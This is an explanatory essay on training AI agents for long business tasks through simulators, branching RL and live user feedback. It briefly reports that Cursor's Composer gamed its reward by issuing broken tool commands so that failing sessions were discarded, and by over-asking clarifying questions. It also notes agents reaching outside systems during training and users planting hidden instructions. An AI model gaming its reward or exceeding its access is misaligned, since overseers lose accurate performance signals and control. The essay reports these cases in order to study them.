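The growth of METR's time horizon is the best-known evidence that agents can use skills from short tasks to do long ones, though the metric measures human working time rather than the wait for feedback. According to the essay *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019 and every four months since 2024. In 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

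In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects AI to reach a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A reader commenting on the post doubted that the underlying horizon is so long, noting that many people could search different parts of a large program for security holes at once, so the work may only require stretches of a few days, repeated many times. Another reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that a coordinating program could cut a project of any length into pieces that a model can handle, and guessed, with little confidence, that most tasks would split into eight-hour pieces.

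If that's right, a year of shopkeeping is a few hundred working days, and an agent that can handle one day can handle them all. But the growth in METR's measure supports this only indirectly. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can often check the result. METR also looked for ways real work might differ. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* quotes METR's paper as saying that it rated the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors it expected to matter for agents.

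The evidence is also incomplete because the laboratories don't publish how long their training episodes are. Completing sixteen-hour tasks after training on one-hour episodes would be good evidence that short practice is enough, but the same result after training on sixteen-hour episodes would show only that models learn what they practise.

Reliability is a further problem. Redwood Research expects the horizon for 90% success on the same software tasks to be only hours or days. If a year consisted of 50 pieces and the agent had to get every one right, a 90% success rate on each would get it through the year about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). A shop survives most mistakes, so the agent's real odds would be better, but a business can't rerun a bad week the way a programmer can rerun a failed test.

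Length is also a poor guide to how much one decision depends on another. In the talk published by AI Engineer, Theta Software's founders point out that a builder can lengthen a task by adding unrelated jobs to it. They think a task is a better test when an early decision changes what the agent should do later, as when one misread log sends an investigation the wrong way. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* argues that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write them, partly because the tasks in a job are bundled together and hard to separate.

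### A buying desk with delayed consequences

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), from the San Francisco company Oro AI, tests both kinds of partial training on a business built around such dependence. Its simulator, SMB Bench, puts a model in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers, called accounts.

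At 5 a.m. each simulated day, the model starts a new conversation with only a status report, the business records and its own notebook. It can make up to 60 tool calls to search the records, compare suppliers' quotes and place orders. It can also protect an account, which means that if the warehouse can't fill that account's order, the simulator buys the missing goods on the local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Fixed rules then determine what happens during the rest of the day.

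Early decisions affect later results in three ways. When a shelf is empty, the records don't show how much more the shop could have sold, so the model may underestimate demand. When an account gets less than it ordered, it may order less in the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce the account's volume by two-thirds. Finally, emergency purchases use up cash the business needs for its next wholesale order.

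The benchmark has six businesses, each in three versions. In the normal version, customers forgive short deliveries. In the customer-loss version, they don't. The supplier-shock version keeps the unforgiving customers, and the cheapest supplier also begins delivering late and cancelling orders on day 21. All three versions look identical on the first morning. The researchers fitted shopping patterns to public retail data and discussed the workflow with wholesalers, but used no private company records. They also screened 42 candidate tasks and kept the 18 where the trouble was large enough to matter, so the results describe businesses selected for delayed consequences, which may be less common in an ordinary quarter.

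### Right diagnosis, wrong order

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 frontier models three times on each of the 18 tasks, which gave 859 usable runs. They compared the models with a simple script, the fixed buying rule, which estimates demand from the last 14 days, corrects for empty shelves, orders from the cheapest supplier with a small buffer, and never changes its method. Only three models made more money than the script on average, and none beat it reliably. A more elaborate script that used wholesalers' know-how made $10,795 a quarter, and a solver given knowledge of the future made $16,923.

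| Buyer | Mean quarterly profit | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$7,749 | +$10,145 | +$6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$7,703 | +$9,346 | +$6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$7,275 | +$12,545 | +$4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | +$6,412 | +$10,051 | +$4,592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +$5,404 | +$10,331 | +$2,941 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +$907 | +$9,401 | −$3,340 |
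| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | +$7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna (last of 16) | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Most of these models can run the business when mistakes have no lasting effect. Claude Opus 5.5 comes within $650 of the script in normal quarters but falls almost $8,000 behind it in the others.

The researchers then read the notebooks of nine models and found that the models often worked out what was wrong but carried on as before. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down a forecast of demand for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days and planned a modest increase, but broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. After bad weeks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 50 notes calling for more stock, but they raised their orders in only eight of those cases. When the researchers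 replayed the episodes and placed the orders described in the notes, the result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

Customer protection shows the same gap. Accounts cut their orders after short deliveries in 323 of the nine models' quarters. In 69 of these, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the drop, and in 12 of those 69 it then protected all six accounts within three days. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 quarters but never protected all six accounts in time. The figure of 12 somewhat understates how well the models did, because some had protected every account early and had nothing left to correct. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, had done so by day 14.

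These failures count against training the parts separately. The models could already estimate demand, read the records and place an order, but they failed to base each day's orders on those estimates and records.

### Two shortcuts that failed

Bansal and colleagues first tried the simplest kind of partial training. They took one decision, how many onions to reorder after a shortage, and scored it each morning on its own. The scores rose, but profit over the 90 days fell. Onions share a truck with other products, and suppliers charge a fee for small loads. Unsold stock ages each day, and every order draws on the same cash. An order that scored well on its own could therefore hurt the business, and in early versions the warehouse refused as many as 306 cases in a quarter.

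They also tried imitation, training Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, to predict 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable runs by frontier models. It became much better at predicting the next call. But when it took control of 24 half-finished quarters on day 60, 17 attempts ended early in errors, such as malformed commands, and none of the 24 beat the original run's result. Without this training, the same model had beaten the original result once.

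This is probably because the public records include the frontier models' actions but not their private reasoning. GPT-6 Astra makes about 26 calls a day and keeps track of them in its reasoning. The copying model learned to make the long series of calls without that reasoning, and every extra call was another chance to make a mistake. The seven attempts that finished earned $1,284 more on average than the untrained model's, but the standard error was $1,763, so the difference could be due to chance.

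### Branching from a saved morning

The method that worked better uses the archived runs as places to start. It relies on branching, which means restoring a saved moment of an episode and running several different continuations from it. Bansal and colleagues trained a newer open model, Qwen3.8-27B, as follows:

1. They choose a quarter that a frontier model has already completed, and a morning between day 60 and day 85.
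2. The simulator replays the frontier model's decisions up to that morning. This restores the stock, the debts, the customers' hidden loyalty and the notebook exactly.
3. The model in training takes over and runs the business to the end of the quarter, which takes between 5 and 30 mornings. It does this four times from the same morning.
4. The same random events happen in all four continuations and in the archived run. If a lorry breaks down on day 71, it breaks down in all of them.
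5. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if it finishes without an error and ends the quarter with more profit than the archived run. Otherwise it earns 0.

The quarter's profit is the change in the value of the business, so it splits into a part from before the branch, A, and a part from after it, B. All the runs share the same A. Comparing a continuation with the archived run therefore gives

(A + B of the continuation) − (A + B of the archived run) = B of the continuation − B of the archived run

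The difference is the same whether the frontier model lost or made $10,000 before the branch. Shared random events remove much of the remaining luck. The history still matters because it determines what the agent has to work with.

In one example, Gemini 4 Argon had ended a supplier-shock quarter with a loss of $3,632. Four continuations from its day 60 went like this:

| Continuation | Ordered on days 60–62 | Short deliveries afterwards | Emergency purchases | Quarter's profit | Reward |
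|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,364 kg | 19.4 kg | $1,997 | −$2,725 | 1 |
| Second | 956 kg | 29.5 kg | $2,893 | −$2,883 | 1 |
| Third, withdrew protection | 667 kg | 109.7 kg | $2,162 | −$3,725 | 0 |
| Fourth, ran out of cash | 642 kg | 60.0 kg | $3,960 | −$3,737 | 0 |

All four quarters lost money. A grader that rewarded only profitable quarters would have given four zeros, and the model would have learned nothing. The comparison with the archived run shows that ordering more in the first three days was associated with a better result.

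The formula that turns rewards into advantages is close to GRPO's, except that it divides by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation. If two of four attempts succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one succeeds, it gets +3, so rare successes have a large effect.

The researchers also tried rewarding the amount of profit directly. A crashed attempt then counted as a $65,000 loss, which lowered the average so much that the other three attempts looked excellent even when they made over $3,000 less than the archived run. The share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the pass-or-fail reward from the same starting points.

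The training run was tiny, with four updates, 64 continuations and about $606 of computing. Half of the 16 groups had uniform results and so gave no training signal. Getting a signal from even the other half depended on good instructions. With the basic instructions, the untrained model beat the archived run in 8.3% of attempts starting from day 60. That rose to 37.5% after the researchers added wholesalers' advice and a formula for estimating demand when a product is out of stock.

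### Results on an unseen business

Bansal and colleagues then had the model run 12 full quarters at a business it hadn't trained on, and compared it with the same model before training, which also ran 12. Both had the same instructions, including to protect every account from the first day.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times the model withdrew customer protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
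| Quarters with full protection on the first day | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Quarters losing over $10,000 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Share of stockout effects recognised in its reasoning | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Mean quarterly profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The trained model recognised shortages about as often as before but stuck to its commitments far more often, the step the frontier models had been missing. Its training covered at most the last third of a quarter, yet it stuck to its commitments from the first day.

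The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true gain could easily be zero. Chance could also explain the drop from three disastrous quarters to one. One quarter with a supplier shock accounts for about 60% of the total gain. In that quarter, the untrained model misread one onion order and issued 31 commands to withdraw protection within two days. If each command counts as a reversal, those 31 make up almost half of the model's reversals over the 12 quarters. On another business, which the researchers used during development, the trained model did better only because the untrained one crashed once and received a fixed penalty. The researchers had set a rule in advance for choosing between the two models, and it favored the untrained one.

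The instructions probably raised profit more than the training did. On the development business, they took the untrained model from a mean loss of $8,599 to a mean profit of $1,216, partly by preventing crashes. On the unseen business, the complete system beat 8 of the 16 frontier models, which had plainer instructions. It still lost money, while GPT-6 Astra made $1,969.

### Skills that exist only across the whole

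A critic could still object that some skills can't be learned in short episodes. A shopkeeper has to keep promises made months ago, notice when a supplier who was once cheap has become expensive, and live with her own early mistakes. An agent that always joins in the last third of the task practises dealing with the results of someone else's decisions. The training algorithm can reinforce only what the agent does after it joins, so the agent never learns directly from an earlier decision, such as one made on day 10.

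The trained model's remaining losses fit this objection. The model kept its promise to protect customers but held too little stock to do so cheaply. Its stock covered 0.89 days of sales on average, while suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver. It made emergency purchases on 72 of the 90 days and spent $11,868 a quarter on them, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. According to the records, for about 90% of that spending, the model had passed over a wholesale offer that the business could have afforded. In 5 of the 12 quarters, the business ran out of cash and the protection failed. The model also relied more on the failing supplier as the quarter went on, although it had recorded the cancellations in its notes. These losses may have a cause other than late practice, because the model was instructed to keep little stock of products that soon lose value.

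One reply is to start the continuations earlier. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting from days 12 to 59, and a trainer who spread the starting points over the whole quarter could cover every decision in some continuation. Starting from other operators' mistakes may even help, since a competent agent would rarely get into such trouble itself and would have little practice in recovering from it.

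Branching earlier helps only if the continuation runs long enough for the consequences to appear. A 30-day continuation is long enough to show a customer cutting its orders three weeks after a short delivery. A lease signed in January that ruins the shop in December needs nearly the full year, unless the grader can estimate the lease's effect much sooner. SMB Bench's grader does something like this on the last day, when it deducts an estimate of the future sales lost because customers were disappointed. It can make that estimate because the researchers wrote the rule by which customers leave.

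Branching also saves less building work than it seems to. The agent skips the first 60 days, but the simulator still has to contain them, along with everything that could happen in the remaining 30.

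## The case that some work has to be learned in the live world

A simulator's behaviour depends on the rules its builders give it. SMB Bench penalises short deliveries because Bansal and colleagues wrote a rule for how disappointed restaurants behave. If real restaurants behave differently, an agent could practise for a thousand simulated quarters without finding out. Supporters of live learning conclude that new knowledge about customers, colleagues and markets has to come from dealing with real ones.

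### What a simulator can't teach

Silver and Sutton, two leading RL researchers, make a broad version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect AI systems to learn mainly from data generated by interacting with their environment, because human data is running out as a source of improvement in fields such as mathematics and coding. An agent would learn continuously over months or years and carry its knowledge from one task to the next. Its rewards would be "grounded", meaning they measure what happens after an action, such as sales or exam results.

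The alternative is for an expert to judge the action before anyone sees its effects, but Silver and Sutton think this limits what an agent can discover. Suppose a retail expert grades a shop agent's plans and dislikes one to sell winter coats in July. Training will then remove the idea, even if it would have made money. A simulator has the same limit when an expert writes its demand rules, and only real customers can show that the expert is wrong.

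Sutton goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. Any simulator is tiny by comparison, so an agent has to keep learning about whichever part of the world it is in. Sutton gave the example of the thoughts of the investors interviewing him, which mattered to him but which he said no synthetic data could supply. He and Javed have a stake in the argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

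An agent trained in a simulator can discover consequences of the rules that the simulator's builders never noticed. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, another of Silver and Sutton's examples, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. Both programs learned in closed worlds that engineers could copy and reset. But an agent can't discover a rule that the builders left out. In a simulated clothing shop, it might find a better way to time its discounts, but it won't learn that customers distrust discounts of exactly 50% unless the demand model includes that distrust.

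Sequoia's Sonya Huang raised self-driving cars as a counterexample, since several newer companies trained their systems mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to compare the simulator with real driving and correct its errors, often more than once. On his account, people learned from the live world and passed on what they learned through the simulator. His reply concedes that simulation can work if someone keeps correcting it. The remaining dispute is over who does the correcting and how many kinds of work justify the cost. Javed wants agents to practise in simulators that they build from their own experience and repair when a prediction fails.

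The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) poses a dilemma for pre-built environments. Either models will soon learn on the job, which makes it pointless to train so many skills into them beforehand, or they won't, and human-level AI isn't close. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he adds that a task must have a checkable result and also be "grindable", meaning that engineers can copy and replay it, like the calendar bug. A thousand agents can't practise buying the same item on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would block them. Engineers can build a replica of the website, but he sees no equivalent for building a company or winning an election.

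Some of the missing knowledge is specific to one organisation. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect asks whether a company would rather hire the smartest person in history or keep someone who has worked there for 30 years. Sometimes it would want the veteran, who may know which supplier's promises to discount and whom to call when a shipment is stuck. Brown argues that a company should train such knowledge into a model because a short prompt can't hold it. He isn't arguing against simulators, and his company sells tools for building them. He thinks cost limits realism more than complexity does, and that builders can save money by simulating only the parts of a system that the agent will visit. A customer service task, for example, might use a small mock database instead of one with millions of records. But builders then need to know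 in advance where the agent will have to look, which is hard when the aim is to discover something new.

### How Cursor trains on its users

Live training already happens in software. Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, which edits a programmer's files on request. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours:

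1. Cursor gives its users the current version of Composer.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, another name for its parameters.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to check that it hasn't become worse at something.
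5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

Composer also trains in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues say this has worked very well. Coding is the task that fits a container best, but they still added live training because the programmer giving the instructions is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer.

Cursor measured the effect of live training on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. Live training seems to have helped a little, but the figures don't show whether the same effort spent on simulated tasks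 would have helped as much.

The live reward also had loopholes. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded session brought no penalty. Cursor then began counting these sessions as failures. Later, Composer began avoiding risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because dissatisfied users expose it, whereas in a simulator it only raises the score. But Cursor caught the excess of questions through its own monitoring, which still required someone to track the right measure.

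### Why this works for a code editor

In simulated training, the algorithm can compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies Cursor's training infrastructure, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a live request gets only one attempt. If a user rejects an edit, the model may have done badly or the request may have been unusually hard. Cursor can't tell which from one case, so it averages over a very large number. According to Patel, Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, gets over 400 million requests a day, and they all train the model on the same thing, which edits users accept.

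The speed of feedback also matters. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so Cursor can train each version on sessions from that version or a nearly identical one. A shop's annual profit arrives too late for this. The company would have to either keep using the version that made the January decisions all year or use its results to adjust a model that now behaves differently. Cursor faces a mild form of this problem as coding tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative, because users will judge a finished job instead of a single edit.

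The model also has to be good before live training starts. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, points out that people won't use a bad model, and without users there is no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first. This weakens Patel's dilemma, since even an agent that can learn on the job needs enough skill beforehand for people to use it. In his later essay, Patel accepts this point and says that training in environments makes an agent competent enough to start gaining real experience.

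| Condition | Cursor | One shop | A trade ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | Hundreds of millions of autocomplete requests a day | Often a few orders a day. StoreBench's fictional shop had about six. | A few negotiations, each with different partners and aims |
| Quick feedback | Within an hour for most edits | Days for a price change, months for customer loyalty or a lease | Months for a reply, years for the effects of an agreement |
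| A signal that is easy to record | Whether the user keeps the edit | Sales and profit, mixed with luck | No agreed measure |
| Mistakes that are easy to undo | Usually, because a programmer can reject an edit | Sometimes, at the cost of a refund or a customer | Rarely, because the other side remembers an offer |

A shop therefore has some of what live training needs. An agent could learn from how customers respond to a new price or product description, and a company running agents in thousands of shops could pool those responses. Andon Labs has put agents in charge of real shops, but a handful of shops can't provide as much feedback as Cursor gets. A ministry can't easily pool its experience with other governments, because it would have to reveal confidential positions to them and may later negotiate against them.

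Another drawback of pooling is that it teaches a model what many shops have in common, while Brown's veteran is valuable for knowing what is peculiar to one. A firm could train its own copy of the model, but Patel (2026) notes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that separate copies are expensive to run. Hardware is efficient when one set of weights produces many texts at once, more than 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek V3 by his rough estimate. A large company with many employees and agents might come near that number, but he estimates that a single user with a personal copy could get less than a hundredth of the efficiency.

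### Learning without changing the weights

An agent can also learn on the job while its weights stay fixed. It can keep its past work in its context (the text the model reads before each action), or write notes and retrieve them later. An agent running a shop might record that a supplier's deliveries arrive two days late and order earlier next time. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field now treats continual learning largely as a problem of managing context. For a single firm or ministry, learning from context or notes is much more practical than Cursor's method, because one clear experience may be enough to change what the agent does.

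Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested how well it works. They built sequences of related problems in six fields, including sales forecasting, poker and questions about an unfamiliar database. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that an agent can work out from earlier problems, such as how the database stores its prices. The researchers ran each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on every problem, averaged the results over five runs, and calculated

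gain = (average score with experience − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

An agent that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has improved by 0.15 of a possible 0.60, a gain of 25%. The best system in the study had a gain of 25.4%. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and simply kept the whole history in context.

| Model | Whole history in context | Model keeps its own notes | Other systems |
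|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems. The table only partly supports this. Mem0, which automatically extracts and retrieves memories, matched plain context on GPT-5.4, and notes helped Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly more than the full history did, though the margins of error overlap. The evidence is clearer against ACE, which maintains a written playbook. It cost $62.80 per run, more than any other system, and improved results less than half as much as plain context did on the same model.

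The differences between fields matter more for running a business or negotiating a trade deal. Experience clearly helped in sales forecasting, where the leading system's scores rose by the third problem and stayed up. It helped very little in poker, the test most like reading an opponent in a negotiation. Agents also held on to early mistakes. In the database task, the tables change halfway through, and models often kept relying on beliefs that the feedback had already contradicted. A shopkeeper needs to be able to drop such beliefs when fashions change.

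Other tests also show real but limited gains. In *AhaBench* (2026), experience raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's score by 12.57 points over fresh attempts at the same stories, but every model lost much of its gain when the researchers withdrew hints. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), which uses simulated physical tasks, practice on basic tasks improved performance on harder, unseen ones, although more practice didn't consistently help more.

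All of these tests give a model with fixed weights a limited amount of experience. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench run to tens of problems, and Asawa and colleagues didn't test methods that change the weights. A year of work would also strain the model's context window. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a model with a million-token window that does ten tasks a day, each of which needs 500,000 tokens of working space and leaves 1,000 tokens of notes. The notes fill the other 500,000 tokens in 50 days. The agent could delete or condense old notes, but it would then have to judge which details it will need months later.

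Patel doubts that notes can ever be enough. He imagines students who each try the saxophone once and leave written advice for the next, and he thinks no amount of advice would let a newcomer play well the first time. The analogy fits physical skill better than shopkeeping, because veteran shopkeepers can write down much of what they know. It may fit negotiation better than shopkeeping, since a sense of when the other side is bluffing is hard to put into words.

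He describes two ways to put such experience into a model's weights that don't need Cursor's millions of users. In on-policy self-distillation, an algorithm trains the original model to make the same word-by-word predictions as a copy that has a long work session in its context. This needs no outside score, but it can pass on only what the copy learned correctly. In the more speculative method, which he calls dreaming, the model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. An earlier program, EfficientZero, did something similar with Atari games, playing dozens of imagined games for each real step. He and Javed both return to simulators, which the agent builds itself and corrects using its live experience.

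Containers may also help teach agents how to learn. A developer could train an agent in thousands of simulated firms, each with different hidden rules, and reward it for working them out quickly. The agent would then have practice in getting to know customers when it entered a real firm, though it wouldn't yet know that firm's customers. Patel thinks the laboratories are betting on something like this and calls the outcome an open empirical question. If it works, an agent would still have to learn about its particular customers on the job, but its weights might not need to change.

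### The cost of practising on real people

A failed attempt in live use affects a person instead of just wasting computing time, as it would in a simulator. Dzhulgakov compares live training to an A/B test in which some users get the worse version. RL also depends on variety, because the algorithm can't find a better action if the agent never tries it. An agent learning to set prices has to try some bad ones, and an agent learning to negotiate has to make some bad offers. Cursor limits the damage by testing each version on code before release, but a ministry has no comparable way to test whether a new version will offend a trading partner.

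Nobody can reset a live shop, so each experiment changes the conditions for the next one and makes the results harder to interpret. If sales fall after a price increase, the agent can't go back to the day before the increase and try the old price on the same customers.

People who know that an agent learns from them can also influence what it learns. Patel worries that users could plant hidden instructions or harmful tendencies in a model that combines lessons from many sessions. Ordinary bargaining could have a similar effect. A supplier who grants discounts only when the agent reveals its budget would be rewarding the disclosure, and a model update that combines lessons from many firms could spread the habit.

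Consent is hard to get because a business deals with people who never chose the software. A programmer who uses Cursor has picked the product, but a supplier who answers a shop's email hasn't agreed to help train the shop's purchasing agent. Patel expects AI labs to offer cheaper service to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse. That may be fair to the shop, but the supplier still hasn't agreed to the training.

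Liability is also harder to settle when the model keeps changing. If an agent promises a refund or signs a bad contract, the shop may have to honour it and then work out whether the fault lies in its own instructions, the developer's training or an update from the night before. Frequent updates also complicate safety checks, because many proposals for regulating AI assume that training ends before release. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead, but Cursor can replace its model several times a day. In 2026, AI laboratories paused some training with tools because agents had reached outside systems during testing or training.

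## How much time and learning signal a long episode costs

A live shop takes three months to produce a quarterly result, however fast its agent works. A simulator can skip the waiting and produce one in hours. The time saved depends partly on the simulated clock, the rule that sets when time passes inside the environment. The agent may still learn little if the result is a single number that depends heavily on luck.

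### Three ways to run the clock

In many simulated businesses, time passes only when the agent acts. In SMB Bench, by Bansal and colleagues, the clock stays at 5 a.m. until the agent issues the command that ends the morning. *ARE* (2025), which introduced a platform for building simulated environments, describes a similar design in Vending-Bench, where new events such as customer purchases arrive together each simulated morning. This kind of clock is easy to build and repeat, and it lets a slow model think for as long as it needs. But an agent trained with it never loses a supplier's offer by taking too long to decide, so it has no reason to learn which decisions deserve long thought.

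The opposite design counts the model's real thinking time. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta, give an agent a simulated smartphone with apps for email, messages, calendars and taxis. The simulated clock keeps moving while the model writes. In one task, the agent asks some colleagues who will order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Longer thinking made GPT-5, a model from 2025, better at ordinary tasks and worse at timed ones:

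| GPT-5's thinking effort | Success on multi-step tasks without a deadline | Success on timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When the researchers stopped counting thinking time, GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4% on the timed tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore do about a third of these tasks, but too slowly to finish any on time.

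The drawback is that the score also depends on the hardware that runs the model. With the same answers, a model could pass on fast hardware and fail on slow hardware. Froger and colleagues keep server outages and usage limits from affecting the clock, but the model's speed still does. Training with this clock would also favour short thinking. That makes sense for ordering a cab, but much less for a shop with six orders a day, where thinking about a price for two minutes does almost no harm.

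StoreBench instead advances its clock using a budget of operations. The shop moves to the next half-day when the agent uses up the current window's operations or ends the window early. Unused operations don't carry over, and a slow model is under the same time pressure as a fast one.

The budget distorts the work, though, because it counts very different actions equally. One operation can read up to 100 rows or ship a single order, whereas real shop software often processes orders in bulk. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found that scores stayed about the same across a tenfold range in how much the models read, so the budget seems to limit shipping and refunds more than reading.

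| When time passes | Example | What it favours | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent acts | SMB Bench, Vending-Bench | Careful work | Thinking costs no simulated time |
| As the model thinks | Gaia2 | Quick decisions | Results depend on hardware |
| As the agent uses up operations | StoreBench | Choosing which jobs to do | Unequal jobs cost the same |

A turn limit in the harness can end an episode before the task is finished. Raghuvanshi and colleagues allowed 150 turns per episode in their training experiment. The untrained model used all 150 in 97 of 99 test episodes and on average reached only window 33 of the 60 to 90 in each task. An agent could therefore raise its score partly by fitting more work into each turn, a skill that a real shop may not need.

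A builder could combine these designs by advancing the simulated clock by a fixed amount for each piece of text the model writes, regardless of the hardware. This would hardly matter for most of a trade negotiation, because a government may take weeks to reply. But on the last night of talks, the added time could make a proposal arrive too late.

### Decades of practice in one training run

The StoreBench training run shows how much calendar time a simulator can save. It had 36 rounds. In each round, the model made six attempts at each of five starting points, and each attempt covered 7 to 15 simulated days. If every attempt ran to the end, the total was:

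36 × 30 = 1,080 episodes

1,080 × 7 days = 7,560 days ≈ 21 years

1,080 × 15 days = 16,200 days ≈ 44 years

Most attempts probably reached the end, because they had only 14 to 30 windows, while the untrained model averaged 33 before it hit the turn limit.

Thirty real shops working at once could gather this experience much faster than one, but the rounds would still have to run one after another, because each round uses the model that the previous one produced. With 15-day episodes, 36 live rounds would take about a year and a half, no matter how many shops took part. With 90-day episodes, a trainer would get about four updates a year from fresh results, and 36 rounds would take almost nine years.

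Mistakes in the training design also waste more time in real-world training. The model learned nothing from its first four rounds on StoreBench, because it lost money so consistently that its attempts got similar scores. Raghuvanshi and colleagues then changed the reward and continued training. With live episodes that each lasted a quarter, those four rounds would have taken a year.

### What still takes real time

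Simulated customers respond at once, but the model still has to make its decisions one after another, because each depends on the results of earlier ones. Qwen3.8, the model that Bansal and colleagues trained, makes about 7.4 calls per simulated morning, where a call is one request to the model for its next output. Its successful training attempts averaged 4,868 tokens per call. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, which is an assumption, a quarter takes:

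90 mornings × 7.4 calls × 4,868 tokens ÷ 100 tokens per second ≈ 32,400 seconds = 9 hours

This is 240 times faster than a real quarter. At the same speed, a simulated year takes about a day and a half. Thirty-six rounds of year-long episodes would take nearly two months, even with unlimited machines.

The model also rereads its history before each action, so the amount it reads grows faster than the episode does. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 10 million tokens over 100 turns and 40 million over 200. At the developers' public prices, a full-year attempt on StoreBench cost $185 on average, ranging from about $40 to $670 depending on the model. At the average price, 1,080 such attempts would cost about $200,000, though a laboratory that runs its own model would probably pay less.

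Builders can limit the rereading. The harness for the StoreBench training run has the model summarise its older history once it reaches about 65,000 tokens. SMB Bench starts a new conversation every morning, which has a similar effect. In both cases, the reading grows roughly in proportion to the length of the episode, but the agent may lose details it didn't write down.

Attempts also finish at different times. Suppose 5% of them take three times as long as the rest. A round of 30 attempts then has a 79% chance of including at least one slow one (1 − 0.95^30). A system that waits for every attempt to finish would take 27 hours instead of nine on most rounds.

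The simplest remedy is to stop every attempt at a fixed number of turns, hours or tokens. But something may have gone wrong in a long attempt, so a tight limit can deprive the agent of practice at dealing with trouble. Another remedy, asynchronous training, updates the model with finished attempts while the others continue. The model may have changed several times by the time a slow attempt ends, which makes the attempt stale, meaning that it shows how an older version of the model behaved.

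A common correction compares how likely the old and new versions are to make the same choice. If the old version had a 10% chance of ordering 50 jackets and the new one has a 20% chance, the algorithm gives that choice double weight. Very large weights can make training unstable, so Bansal and colleagues cap them at four. Using the same attempts for several updates creates a similar problem. Raghuvanshi and colleagues made ten updates from each batch in rounds 5 to 20, then only one in later rounds. Someone training live, with four batches a year, would have a strong incentive to reuse each batch many times.

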